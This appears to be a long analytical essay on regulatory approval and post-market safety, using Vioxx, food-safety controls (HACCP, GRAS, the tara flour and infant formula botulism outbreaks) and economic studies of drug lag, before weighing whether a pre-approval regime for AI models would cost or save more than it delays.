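The FDA can order a recall of unsafe food, but not of most drugs. Instead it asks the company to withdraw the drug, and the company, which also risks lawsuits, usually agrees. This can take a long time. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, was withdrawn in Britain in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. David Graham, then a senior drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the agency's other measures in the meantime were "utterly ineffective" (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). His testimony was mainly about another drug, Vioxx.

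### Vioxx

Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx blocked only the other, so Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

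Merck then tested the benefit for the stomach in a larger trial, VIGOR, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to a high dose of Vioxx or to naproxen. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding than naproxen, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them by making blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. For that to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of every 20 heart attacks. With so few cases, some of the gap could have been chance, and the data were compatible with a heart attack rate on Vioxx anywhere from about 1.7 to 20 times the rate on naproxen. Aspirin prevents perhaps a third of heart attacks.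 If naproxen prevented the same share, the expected ratio would be 1.5, just outside that range, so Merck's explanation was possible but a weak basis for reassuring millions of patients.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR trial of Vioxx in November 2000 with three heart attacks left out, all in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about all three more than four months before publication. According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Leaving them out lowered the ratio of heart attacks in the Vioxx group to those in the comparison group only from 5 to 4.25. The omission gave more support to a secondary claim, that the extra risk was limited to patients who should already have been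 taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, there were 12 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the comparison group, but the published analysis had used 9 and 4.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed the problem in February 2001, and the label changed in April 2002. Graham complained that the new information was not in the "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Meanwhile, Merck was spending over $100 million a year on advertising to consumers, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol in *Failing the Public Health* (2004). Topol and two colleagues had called in 2001 for a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart, but nobody ran one. He blamed the FDA as well as Merck and wrote that the agency could have ordered the trial, though its legal power to demand new trials of drugs already on sale was weak until 2007.

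The decisive evidence of harm came from a trial that Merck ran to test whether Vioxx stopped polyps, which are growths in the bowel, from coming back. Merck gave 2,586 patients either a standard dose or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, found that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of its safety board.

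Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day, though the FDA had not asked it to. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

The first report of the trial found extra risk only after 18 months of treatment, which was some comfort to people who had taken Vioxx briefly. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), weakened that claim because its data were compatible with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

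Reports from individual doctors were unlikely to expose the problem, because no doctor could have noticed the higher rate among their own patients. At the rates in the polyp trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen one such event about every 16 months, compared with one every two and a half years among 50 similar patients on placebo.

Pooling the trials might have exposed the risk much earlier. Joseph Ross and colleagues later combined Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found that by December 2000, patients on Vioxx were already dying or having clotting events at 2.18 times the rate of those on placebo (reported by HealthDay). Merck said their methods were flawed, and MDedge noted that all of them were current or former consultants for people suing the company. That is a reason for caution, but comparing Vioxx with placebo avoids the argument about naproxen, and their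 ratio is close to the 1.92 found in the polyp trial.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Every estimate multiplies an excess risk by the number of people exposed, and both numbers are uncertain. Topol applied the polyp trial's rate of 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients to 10 million users, which gives 160,000. But the trial's patients took Vioxx for 2.4 years on average, and many ordinary users took it for much less time.

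Graham and his colleagues had studied the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital network. High doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times that of a rival drug, Celebrex, and lower doses raised it to 1.5 times. From this they estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Graham also made an estimate using the risks in Merck's trials instead, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases, and he thought that 30–40% of these people had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed the figures at the same hearing.

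The British regulator estimated that this class of painkillers caused about three extra clotting events per 1,000 patients a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. That is lower than the figure of about seven implied by the polyp trial. The evidence seems to support an estimate of tens of thousands of extra heart attacks in America. The number of deaths is much less certain, because ten patients died in each group of the polyp trial.

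### Who had to prove what, after approval

Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and the safety office could only try to persuade the approving office. He said his managers had pressed him to change his conclusions, and one called the Kaiser study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. The *Lancet* published the study in February 2005.

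Graham also argued that the FDA applied the wrong standard of proof to drugs already on sale. He said it treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, so uncertainty that would have prevented approval instead kept the drug on the market. Graham was in open conflict with his managers, and his account of them may be unfair. But his argument about the standard of proof does not depend on that account, and the history of VIGOR supports it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA its current powers to require studies, label changes and restricted distribution, but it did not create an independent safety office.

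### How often do serious problems emerge?

In a 2017 JAMA study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one "safety event", meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) lists 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker.

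Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline. The deadline result might mean that rushed reviews miss problems, or that reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them most.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. This percentage is much higher than Downing's, but it includes ordinary label warnings, which he did not count. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

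For 13 of the 52, the FDA had required the company to examine safety in its confirmatory studies. Twelve of those 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer study probably found more harms, although the FDA may also have required it where it already expected safety problems.

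## How is food kept safe when most of it is never approved?

Most food goes on sale without government approval. A large supermarket stocks tens of thousands of products, companies often change their recipes, and each batch differs a little from the last. Food law therefore mainly controls how companies make food. Regulators inspect factories, look for outbreaks of illness and get bad batches off the shelves. Only a few things, mostly new ingredients, need approval in advance.

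### Controlling the process

Testing the finished food works badly when contamination is rare. Suppose that 1 can in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria. If a company tests 60 cans, the chance that it finds no bad ones is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to open about 3,000 cans, which it then couldn't sell, to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

When the food company Pillsbury made food for astronauts in the 1960s, testing enough of each batch to show that it was safe would have used up most of the batch. Pillsbury worked with NASA and the US Army to develop a method now called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A company using it works out in advance what could go wrong, finds the steps at which it can prevent this, and monitors those steps continuously.

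| Element | In a dairy |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Raw milk may contain harmful bacteria, such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria* |
| Critical control point | The heating step, which kills them |
| Limit | At least 72°C for at least 15 seconds |
| Measurement | A thermometer reads the temperature at the end of a tube; the tube's length and the speed of the pump fix the time |
| Corrective action | A valve sends underheated milk back to be heated again, and staff look for the fault |
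| Record | A chart shows the temperature and every diversion, and inspectors can read it later |

The limit comes from experiments on how much heat kills the toughest harmful bacteria. Staff also verify that the system works, for example by testing the milk for an enzyme that proper heating destroys.

Milk caused about a quarter of recorded American outbreaks from food and water in 1938, and it now causes less than 1%. Pasteurisation helped bring about this decline, as did refrigeration and healthier herds. But pasteurisation doesn't protect milk from contamination after heating. In 1985, pasteurised milk from an Illinois dairy caused more than 16,000 confirmed *Salmonella* infections, and investigators suspected that raw milk had leaked into it after heating.

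### Plans, inspections and recalls

The European Union requires nearly all food businesses except farms to use HACCP. The United States first required it for seafood, meat and juice. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended a broader version to most other food factories. Each factory must write its own safety plan, which also covers allergens, cleaning and suppliers. The FDA does not approve these plans in advance, but inspectors compare the plan and records with what they see when they visit. The act also requires importers to check that their foreign suppliers meet American standards.

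These visits can be years apart. The 2011 act requires one at least every three years for high-risk American factories and every five years for the others. FDA inspects infant formula plants every year, which it says a 2022 act requires. By contrast, the Department of Agriculture has inspectors present whenever a slaughterhouse is operating.

Inspectors cannot check all food, so the authorities also watch for illness. Public laboratories sequence the DNA of bacteria from patients and compare the results nationally. If patients in several states have almost identical strains, they probably ate the same food, and a matching strain in a leftover package is strong evidence of which food it was. Drug regulators seldom have evidence this strong, because a drug's harm can look like ordinary illness, as when Vioxx caused heart attacks.

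Investigators then have to find the rest of the batch. American food companies must record who supplied them and whom they supplied, so investigators may have to trace a product from one company to the next. A stricter rule under the 2011 act will require companies to attach a lot code to certain high-risk foods, such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, and to produce the records within 24 hours. The FDA finalized the rule in 2022, but Congress has delayed enforcement until July 2028.

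Finally, the company recalls the food, usually before the FDA has to use its power to order it.

### The ingredients that need approval

A new additive, such as a sweetener or preservative, does need the FDA's approval in the United States. The company submits data on the additive's chemistry and intended use, along with toxicity studies, mostly in animals. Toxicologists typically take the highest dose that did no harm and divide it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and from one person to another. If that dose in rats is 500 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake is 5 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg a day for a 60 kg person.

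The standard is a reasonable certainty of no harm. Unlike the standard for drugs, it does not allow weighing harms against benefits, so a brighter colour in a sweet cannot make up for liver damage. The evidence also has to cover a lifetime of eating by everyone, including infants and pregnant women. But companies do not normally have to run large human trials like those for drugs.

In the European Union, companies may use only the food additives on an official list. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the evidence, and the European Commission makes the legal decision with the member states. *Novel foods*, such as insects, also need authorisation. These are foods that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. Foods with at least 25 years of safe use elsewhere have a quicker route, but the company must still apply, and the authorities can object before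 sales begin.

### "Generally recognized as safe"

When the US Congress began to require approval for food additives in 1958, it made a large exemption for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). This was sensible for vinegar and pepper, but the exemption also covers new substances if the scientific evidence is good enough. A company may make that judgement itself and start selling the substance without telling the FDA.

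On paper, the evidence has to be as good as the evidence for an additive. FDA's *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024) explains that the evidence should ordinarily be published too, because experts cannot generally recognise an ingredient as safe if they have not been able to read the evidence for it. But nobody outside the company has to check that these requirements are met.

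Companies may notify the FDA voluntarily, and many do. The agency's economic analysis, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, counts 1,309 notices from 1998 to March 2025. The FDA had finished with 1,215 of them. It had no questions about 961, found an insufficient basis for safety in 23, and stopped evaluating the other 231, or 19%, at the company's request. Some of those companies probably expected a rejection, so the 2% rejection rate understates how many notices were inadequate. Withdrawing a notice does not in itself stop a company from selling the substance, because notification is voluntary.

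The FDA does not know how many substances companies have cleared without notifying it, but it assumes 1,000 to 3,000. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study, and the upper one is little more than a guess. The range also leaves out 1,740 flavourings whose clearance relies on the judgement of a trade association's expert panel.

### Tara flour

In 2022, the American company Daily Harvest sold a frozen meat substitute called French Lentil + Leek Crumbles. One ingredient was tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of a Peruvian tree. The FDA learned of illnesses on 17 June, and the company recalled the product six days later. By October the agency had received 393 reports of illness, including 133 hospitalisations, and many patients had signs of liver damage. William Marler, a lawyer who represented 339 of the victims, writes that nearly forty people had their gallbladders removed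 (Marler (2026), in *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour*).

According to *Ingesting Risk*, by the Harvard health law centre CHLPI, inspectors found no manufacturing problem at the factory and no contamination. The crumbles contained only what was on the label.

Daily Harvest identified tara flour as the likely cause. Marler reports, from the FDA's account, that the agency asked for records showing that the company had concluded the flour was safe and received none. In May 2024, almost two years after the outbreak, the FDA announced that tara flour was not GRAS and was therefore an unapproved additive. Its toxicologists had found no history of use in food before 1958 and no adequate safety study. An unpublished rat study was too short, used doses that were too low and left out important measurements. Eight months before the FDA's announcement, Canada had warned businesses off the flour.

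The FDA also said it had found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak (FDA (2024)). Researchers have suggested that the cause may have been an unusual amino acid in the flour, which raised a marker of liver damage in mice, or accidental contamination with a rare metal. Neither theory has strong support yet. Still, doctors linked two cases of acute liver injury to another company's fruit smoothie, which also contained tara flour. That makes the flour a much more likely cause than if only one product had been involved.

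The lack of evidence that tara flour was safe was enough to make it illegal, so the agency did not have to prove that it was harmful. The seller had always been responsible for proving that the flour was safe, but nobody checked whether the seller had done so until hundreds of people were ill.

### Where the reform stands

In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the self-declared route. The agency proposed a much milder rule in August 2026. Companies would have to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, and the notices would go into a public inventory. But companies would not need the agency's approval, and officials confirmed in October that the exemption would remain (Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

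The proposal would address withdrawn notices, at least formally. According to Food Safety Magazine, a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer count as having notified the agency. But a company that received an unfavourable answer would still have met its duty to notify, and the FDA would have to take separate action to stop sales. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) explains that the agency would treat a failure to notify as only one factor in choosing which substances to review.

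Marler supports the rule but argues that it would not have kept the crumbles off the market, since a company could notify the FDA after it began selling. He has an interest in the matter, but he seems to be right, based on the text of the proposal. He also objects that companies could file a simpler form for substances already on sale, without the safety evidence. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, make a similar complaint for Consumer Reports and doubt that the FDA has enough staff to handle the notices.

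The FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year, not counting any new safety studies. That is less than the cost of one pivotal drug trial, which suggests how little new evidence the rule would require. The rule is still a proposal. Comments were due by 9 December 2026, but the agency has extended the deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time (Beach (2026), in *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*). Even before the extension, Marler expected that no company would have to notify the agency before 2029.

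### Botulism in infant formula

In the tara flour case, the suspected cause was an ingredient that the makers had added on purpose. The 2025 infant formula outbreak was instead a failure of process control involving *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium whose tough, dormant spores are common in soil and dust. Adults usually swallow the spores without harm, but in a baby's gut they can grow and release a toxin that causes weakness and, in severe cases, stops the baby breathing.

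A Californian public health programme that supplies the treatment for infant botulism noticed the pattern first. From 1 August to 10 November, 84 American babies received the treatment. Of these, 36 had drunk powdered formula, and 15 of those had drunk one brand, ByHeart, according to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025). ByHeart had about 1% of the market, so fewer than one of the 36 would be expected to have drunk it by chance. This comparison is like the proportional reporting ratio for drugs, but more convincing, because sales figures show roughly how many babies used the product.

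The recall was quick. Federal officials recommended one on 7 November, ByHeart recalled two lots the next day, and by 11 November it had recalled all its formula. Getting the cans out of shops took longer. The FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers in December and was still hearing of recalled formula on shelves in late January. In total, 48 babies in 17 states fell ill. All of them went to hospital and survived.

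Detection had been much slower than the recall. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed older cases, it added ten to the outbreak, the earliest from December 2023 (CDC (2025)). It later excluded three cases from the total, but some babies probably fell ill well over a year before anyone suspected the formula.

FDA inspectors had visited all three of the company's plants in the two years before the recall. In Iowa they found faulty manufacturing practices in February 2025 and left the company to correct them voluntarily. In Oregon, a month later, they found nothing that required action. They judged practices at the Pennsylvania plant poor enough for official action in January 2024, but it had already stopped operating. None of these inspections found the botulism spores.

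More testing for *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter*, which formula makers already have to test for, would not have helped much. Proper heating kills those bacteria, but botulism spores survive pasteurisation, and FDA (2026) told campaigners that the spores need different controls and tests. Those tests can take more than two weeks, few laboratories can do them, and a negative result does not prove that a can is safe. No botulism outbreak from infant formula had been documented in the United States before, so the hazard had not seemed urgent.

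Investigators traced five lots of formula back through 14 base mixes and 8 lots of milk powder to 33 lots of liquid milk (FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025*). Genetic tests matched bacteria in the milk powder to bacteria in the formula and in a sick baby. But the tests also found 17 different strains, and by the end of February 2026 the FDA could not say how the contamination had happened.

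### What continuous control offers

Process control suits products that change too often to judge one by one. A dairy does not need permission for each tanker of milk, but the 72°C limit applies whenever the plant runs. If the heater fails, the valve sends the milk back before anyone drinks it. A drug's approval, by contrast, rests mostly on trials that ended before sales began, though drug factories must also control their processes.

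Process control works only if someone knows what the hazard is, has a measurement that reliably predicts it, and knows what level is safe. Decades of research have given dairies all three for the common bacteria in milk. Formula makers did not have them for botulism, and anyone who audits an AI developer's safety procedures will have to ask whether the developer has them. Even perfect process control ensures only that a company makes what it meant to make. It could not have shown that tara flour was safe to eat, which is why food law still requires separate evidence on new ingredients.

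## Do approval regimes save more lives than they cost?

Economists have studied this question since the 1970s and still disagree about whether approval regimes save lives on balance. Most of their studies estimate something narrower, such as the harm from a year's delay in approval. The evidence gives good reasons to review drugs quickly and to accept weaker proof for deadly diseases, but much less reason to let companies sell untested drugs.

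### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that is harmful or useless, or it can reject or delay one that works. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing one increases the other. Larger trials reduce both errors, but they take longer, and patients who need the drug have to wait.

Regulators can cause deaths by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or rejecting a beneficial one, but they are blamed much more for the first. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains that a harmful drug has identifiable victims, whose families can testify and whose pictures appear in newspapers. Someone who dies because a heart drug is two years late has probably never heard of it. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held so many hearings criticising approvals that he could not count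 them, but he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug.

Patients who know what they are waiting for can push regulators to allow access sooner. Out of Control recounts that in 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments. The agency set up accelerated approval four years later.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

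The best-known attack on drug approval is by the economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress had required proof of effectiveness. To test whether the law caused the drop, Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the market two years before and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

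Losing new drugs harms patients only if those drugs would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. But new drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets one year after launch and still had 8.3% after four years, at slightly lower prices. He concluded that patients had wasted very little on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the law was costing patients about $330–400 million a year overall, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. The article doesn't estimate lives saved or lost, and it leaves out safety.

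The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had started before the law, although Peltzman's model already allowed for that. It also said the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman answered that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change.

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, also thinks the FDA is too strict but makes a better objection. New drugs became rarer in other countries too, and companies may have become more cautious of their own accord after thalidomide. Peltzman had a partial answer. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. That suggests the law had a large effect, although two years is a short baseline.

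The weakest part of the study is its use of sales to judge whether drugs work. A useless drug can sell steadily for years, for the same reasons that trials need a comparison group and blinding. The review of older drugs that the FDA commissioned in 1966 supports this objection. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate left out, but people had still bought them.

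Peltzman probably showed that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, but not that the missing drugs were worth having. The claim that they were is still popular. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a recent article that calls the law a bigger tragedy than thalidomide because of the lives lost for lack of new drugs.

### The drug lag

Other critics looked for drugs that Americans received late. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States was well behind. He also surveyed doctors and found that British doctors considered the missing drugs important, while American doctors mostly did not know about them. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained from its caution.

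At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two beta blockers, which slow the heart. Practolol was an unfortunate example, because Gieringer's table of drug disasters includes it, with about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain by 1975, of which 100 were severe.

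Wardell was still right that there was a lag. FDA staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block heart drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau conceded that some medicines available only abroad were improvements, and called any lag an inevitable result of American standards.

Gieringer estimated how many Americans died because of the delay in approving the beta blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks. The FDA approved this use in November 1981, seven months after a study had shown that it worked. Since the drug could save an estimated 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, he attributed roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the delay. The total is 45,000 to 70,000 if the delay is counted from 1974, when there was already some evidence for beta blockers.

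The smaller figure is more believable, but it assumes that every suitable patient would have received timolol at once. The larger one also assumes that the FDA should have trusted the early evidence, although the drugs for irregular heartbeats show how badly a promising heart treatment can turn out. Doctors could instead have prescribed propranolol, another beta blocker already on sale in America.

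Gieringer's broader estimate is that a one-year delay in all new drugs would cause 37,000 to 76,000 additional American deaths per decade. He used death statistics and the opinions of medical experts to estimate that new drugs had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. The lower figure is a drop of about 1.85 per 100,000 for each year of progress. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's death rate would have been higher by that amount. In a population of 200 million, that is 3,700 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 in a decade.

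This is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm a delay would do, but it does not show how much delay the FDA caused. Gieringer acknowledges that drugs approved before 1962, when the agency was quick, saved most of the lives counted in his table. He also notes that doctors made little use of blood-pressure drugs, which account for much of the benefit, until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first approvals.

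The United States no longer lags behind Europe in reviewing new drugs. From 2011 to 2015, the FDA took a median of 306 days to review a new drug and the EMA took 383, according to PharmTech's *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA* (2017). *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* found that companies applied to the FDA first for 70% of drugs approved from 2014 to 2018. Median review times at five regulators ranged only from 9.2 to 14.1 months, but companies applied to the Australian regulator a median of 18.5 months late. A country may therefore get a drug late mainly because the company was slow to apply there.

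Comparing countries cannot show the harm done by a requirement they all share. If every regulator demands a four-year trial, patients everywhere wait four years and no country appears to lag.

### Did faster review do harm?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines on most applications. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the resulting faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Even on extreme assumptions, it estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of about 56,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun estimate a gain of $18–31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion.

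That "extreme" limit is probably too low. It relied on adverse event reports, which miss most cases and included only 1,349 deaths for Vioxx. At the 16.2 lost years per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, between 11,000 and 19,000 deaths would cancel the whole gain. David Graham's higher estimates imply at least 26,000 deaths, although the true number is very uncertain. It is also unclear how much of this harm was due to faster review. The first trial to show extra heart attacks reported 13 months after Vioxx's six-month review ended, so a two-year review, common in earlier decades, might have caught the problem.

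One widely used drug can therefore decide whether years of faster approvals look good or bad. An emergency can also make faster approval look good. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2022) finds that accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also points out that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unregulated ones, a harm of delay that other studies leave out. But the vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so they support running trials and reviews quickly but give little reason to skip them.

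### How strong should the evidence be?

A cancer patient with months to live has less to lose from a useless drug than someone with a mild illness. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) use this idea to calculate which trial design minimises the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones.

The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov and colleagues find that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times looser. For prostate cancer, they find it is 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual threshold.

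The difference comes mainly from how much harm each disease does. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) score this harm from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using national figures for deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of a typical medical treatment 0.07. The disease scores reflect existing treatments, so a dangerous disease with good treatments can score low.

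As a simplified example, suppose that half of all drugs tested work, and that a trial with a 2.5% significance threshold detects 90% of the working ones. With the same number of patients, a 25% threshold would detect about 99.5%.

| | 2.5% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 2.5% | 25% |
| Working drugs that fail | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 pancreatic cancer patients | 36.4 | 10.5 |
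| Expected harm per 1,000 prostate cancer patients | 3.4 | 8.9 |

The first pancreatic figure has two parts. Useless drugs that pass contribute 0.5 × 0.025 × 70 = 0.9, because their side effects do 70 units of harm per 1,000 patients. Working drugs that fail contribute 0.5 × 0.10 × 710 = 35.5. Since nearly all the harm comes from working drugs that fail, loosening the threshold reduces the total. For prostate cancer, failing a working drug does only 50 units of harm per 1,000 patients, so the stricter threshold is better.

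The full model also calculates the best trial size. Each extra patient makes the result more reliable but delays a working drug for everyone else. In the 2015 version, the best size is 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

The results depend heavily on what share of the tested drugs work. If one in ten works instead of half, the stricter threshold is better even for pancreatic cancer, with 8.7 units of harm against 16.1 for the looser one. A looser threshold might lower that share, because companies would find it worthwhile to test weaker candidates. The model counts only harm to health, not what patients and insurers spend on useless drugs.

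I would therefore not trust the exact percentages, but the main conclusion, that a single threshold for all diseases is hard to defend, seems right. The FDA's draft guidance from June already moves away from a single threshold.

### What the death counts leave out

Most of these calculations assume that the evidence about drugs would exist without regulation, but much of it exists only because regulators require it. If a company could sell a drug without a trial, it would often have little reason to run one, since a bad result could ruin a profitable product. Companies have delayed starting follow-up studies that the FDA requires after approval, which supports this view.

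This is a problem for Gieringer's alternative, "informed choice", in which companies could sell any drug with suitable warnings, and patients and doctors would decide whether to take the risk. That is attractive for a dying patient who has tried everything else. For most patients, though, the warning would often have to say that nobody knew whether the drug worked, and the company would have little incentive to find out.

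Trials also produce knowledge that helps people who never take the drug. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's requirements made companies invest in research and documentation, and built up a field of expertise. The agency's analyses sometimes contradict those of the drug companies. Its files also contained records of failed antidepressant trials that journals had not published.

Requiring approval also keeps useless drugs off the market, including those that companies abandon after a failed trial and never submit. Without the requirement, some of these would go on sale, and patients might take them instead of drugs that work.

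Some harms of approval are missing too. Gieringer's count of deaths leaves out people who survived a stroke but were disabled by it, and drugs that companies never developed because testing was too expensive. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such drugs there are.

### Would approval for AI repeat the drug lag?

*Out of Control* argues that an AI regulator would be too cautious, as the FDA is, and that its delays would do more damage. FDA officials are blamed for harmful drugs but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting, and an AI regulator would have the same incentives. Delaying one general-purpose model would delay all of its uses, including helping doctors read scans, finding weaknesses in software, detecting fraud and speeding up research.

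The essay adds that large companies could pay for lawyers and withstand the delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not. It suggests that requiring permission for a tool that generates speech could violate the First Amendment. It also objects that "proven safe" means little until someone decides what counts as safe and how long the proof may take. It recommends voluntary testing, common standards and rapid responses to specific threats instead, with early access for people who defend computer networks.

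The point about incentives is convincing, and Schmidt's experience with Congress supports it. The claim about scale is harder to assess. The essay cites a death toll from FDA delays of "tens of thousands per decade". This matches Gieringer's estimate, which is a rough calculation of how many deaths a delay would cause.

Gieringer's method is still useful for thinking about AI. If every new model arrived a month late, users would always be a month behind where they could have been. They would still have the previous model, whereas a patient waiting for the first effective drug may have no effective treatment. How much users lost would depend on how much better the new model was and how long the check took. A check as long as a drug's clinical development would clearly be too slow. Users would lose far less from a check of up to a month, like the voluntary one in President Trump's June order,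 though they would lose more if AI progress sped up.

Supporters of approval can reply that AI often harms people who did not choose to use it. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, police forces, banks and hospitals often use AI on other people, who may not know about it or be able to object. If a hacker uses an AI model to steal someone's data, the victim never agreed to that risk. Warnings to the buyer do not protect these people, so informed choice is a weaker alternative for AI than for drugs.

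Some of the harm may also be irreversible. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients stopped taking it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. In the example above, if a wrongly approved drug did ten times as much harm, the strict threshold would be better even for pancreatic cancer, with 44 units of harm against 89. The possibility of severe, lasting harm can therefore justify caution even when a product has large benefits.

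This reply is strong for the most capable models, especially open-weight ones, and weak for the many AI products whose mistakes are small and easy to correct. It also doesn't remove the harm caused by delay, which can also fall on people who had no choice. If a hospital gets a better security tool too late to stop an attack, its patients suffer, and some of that harm is permanent too.

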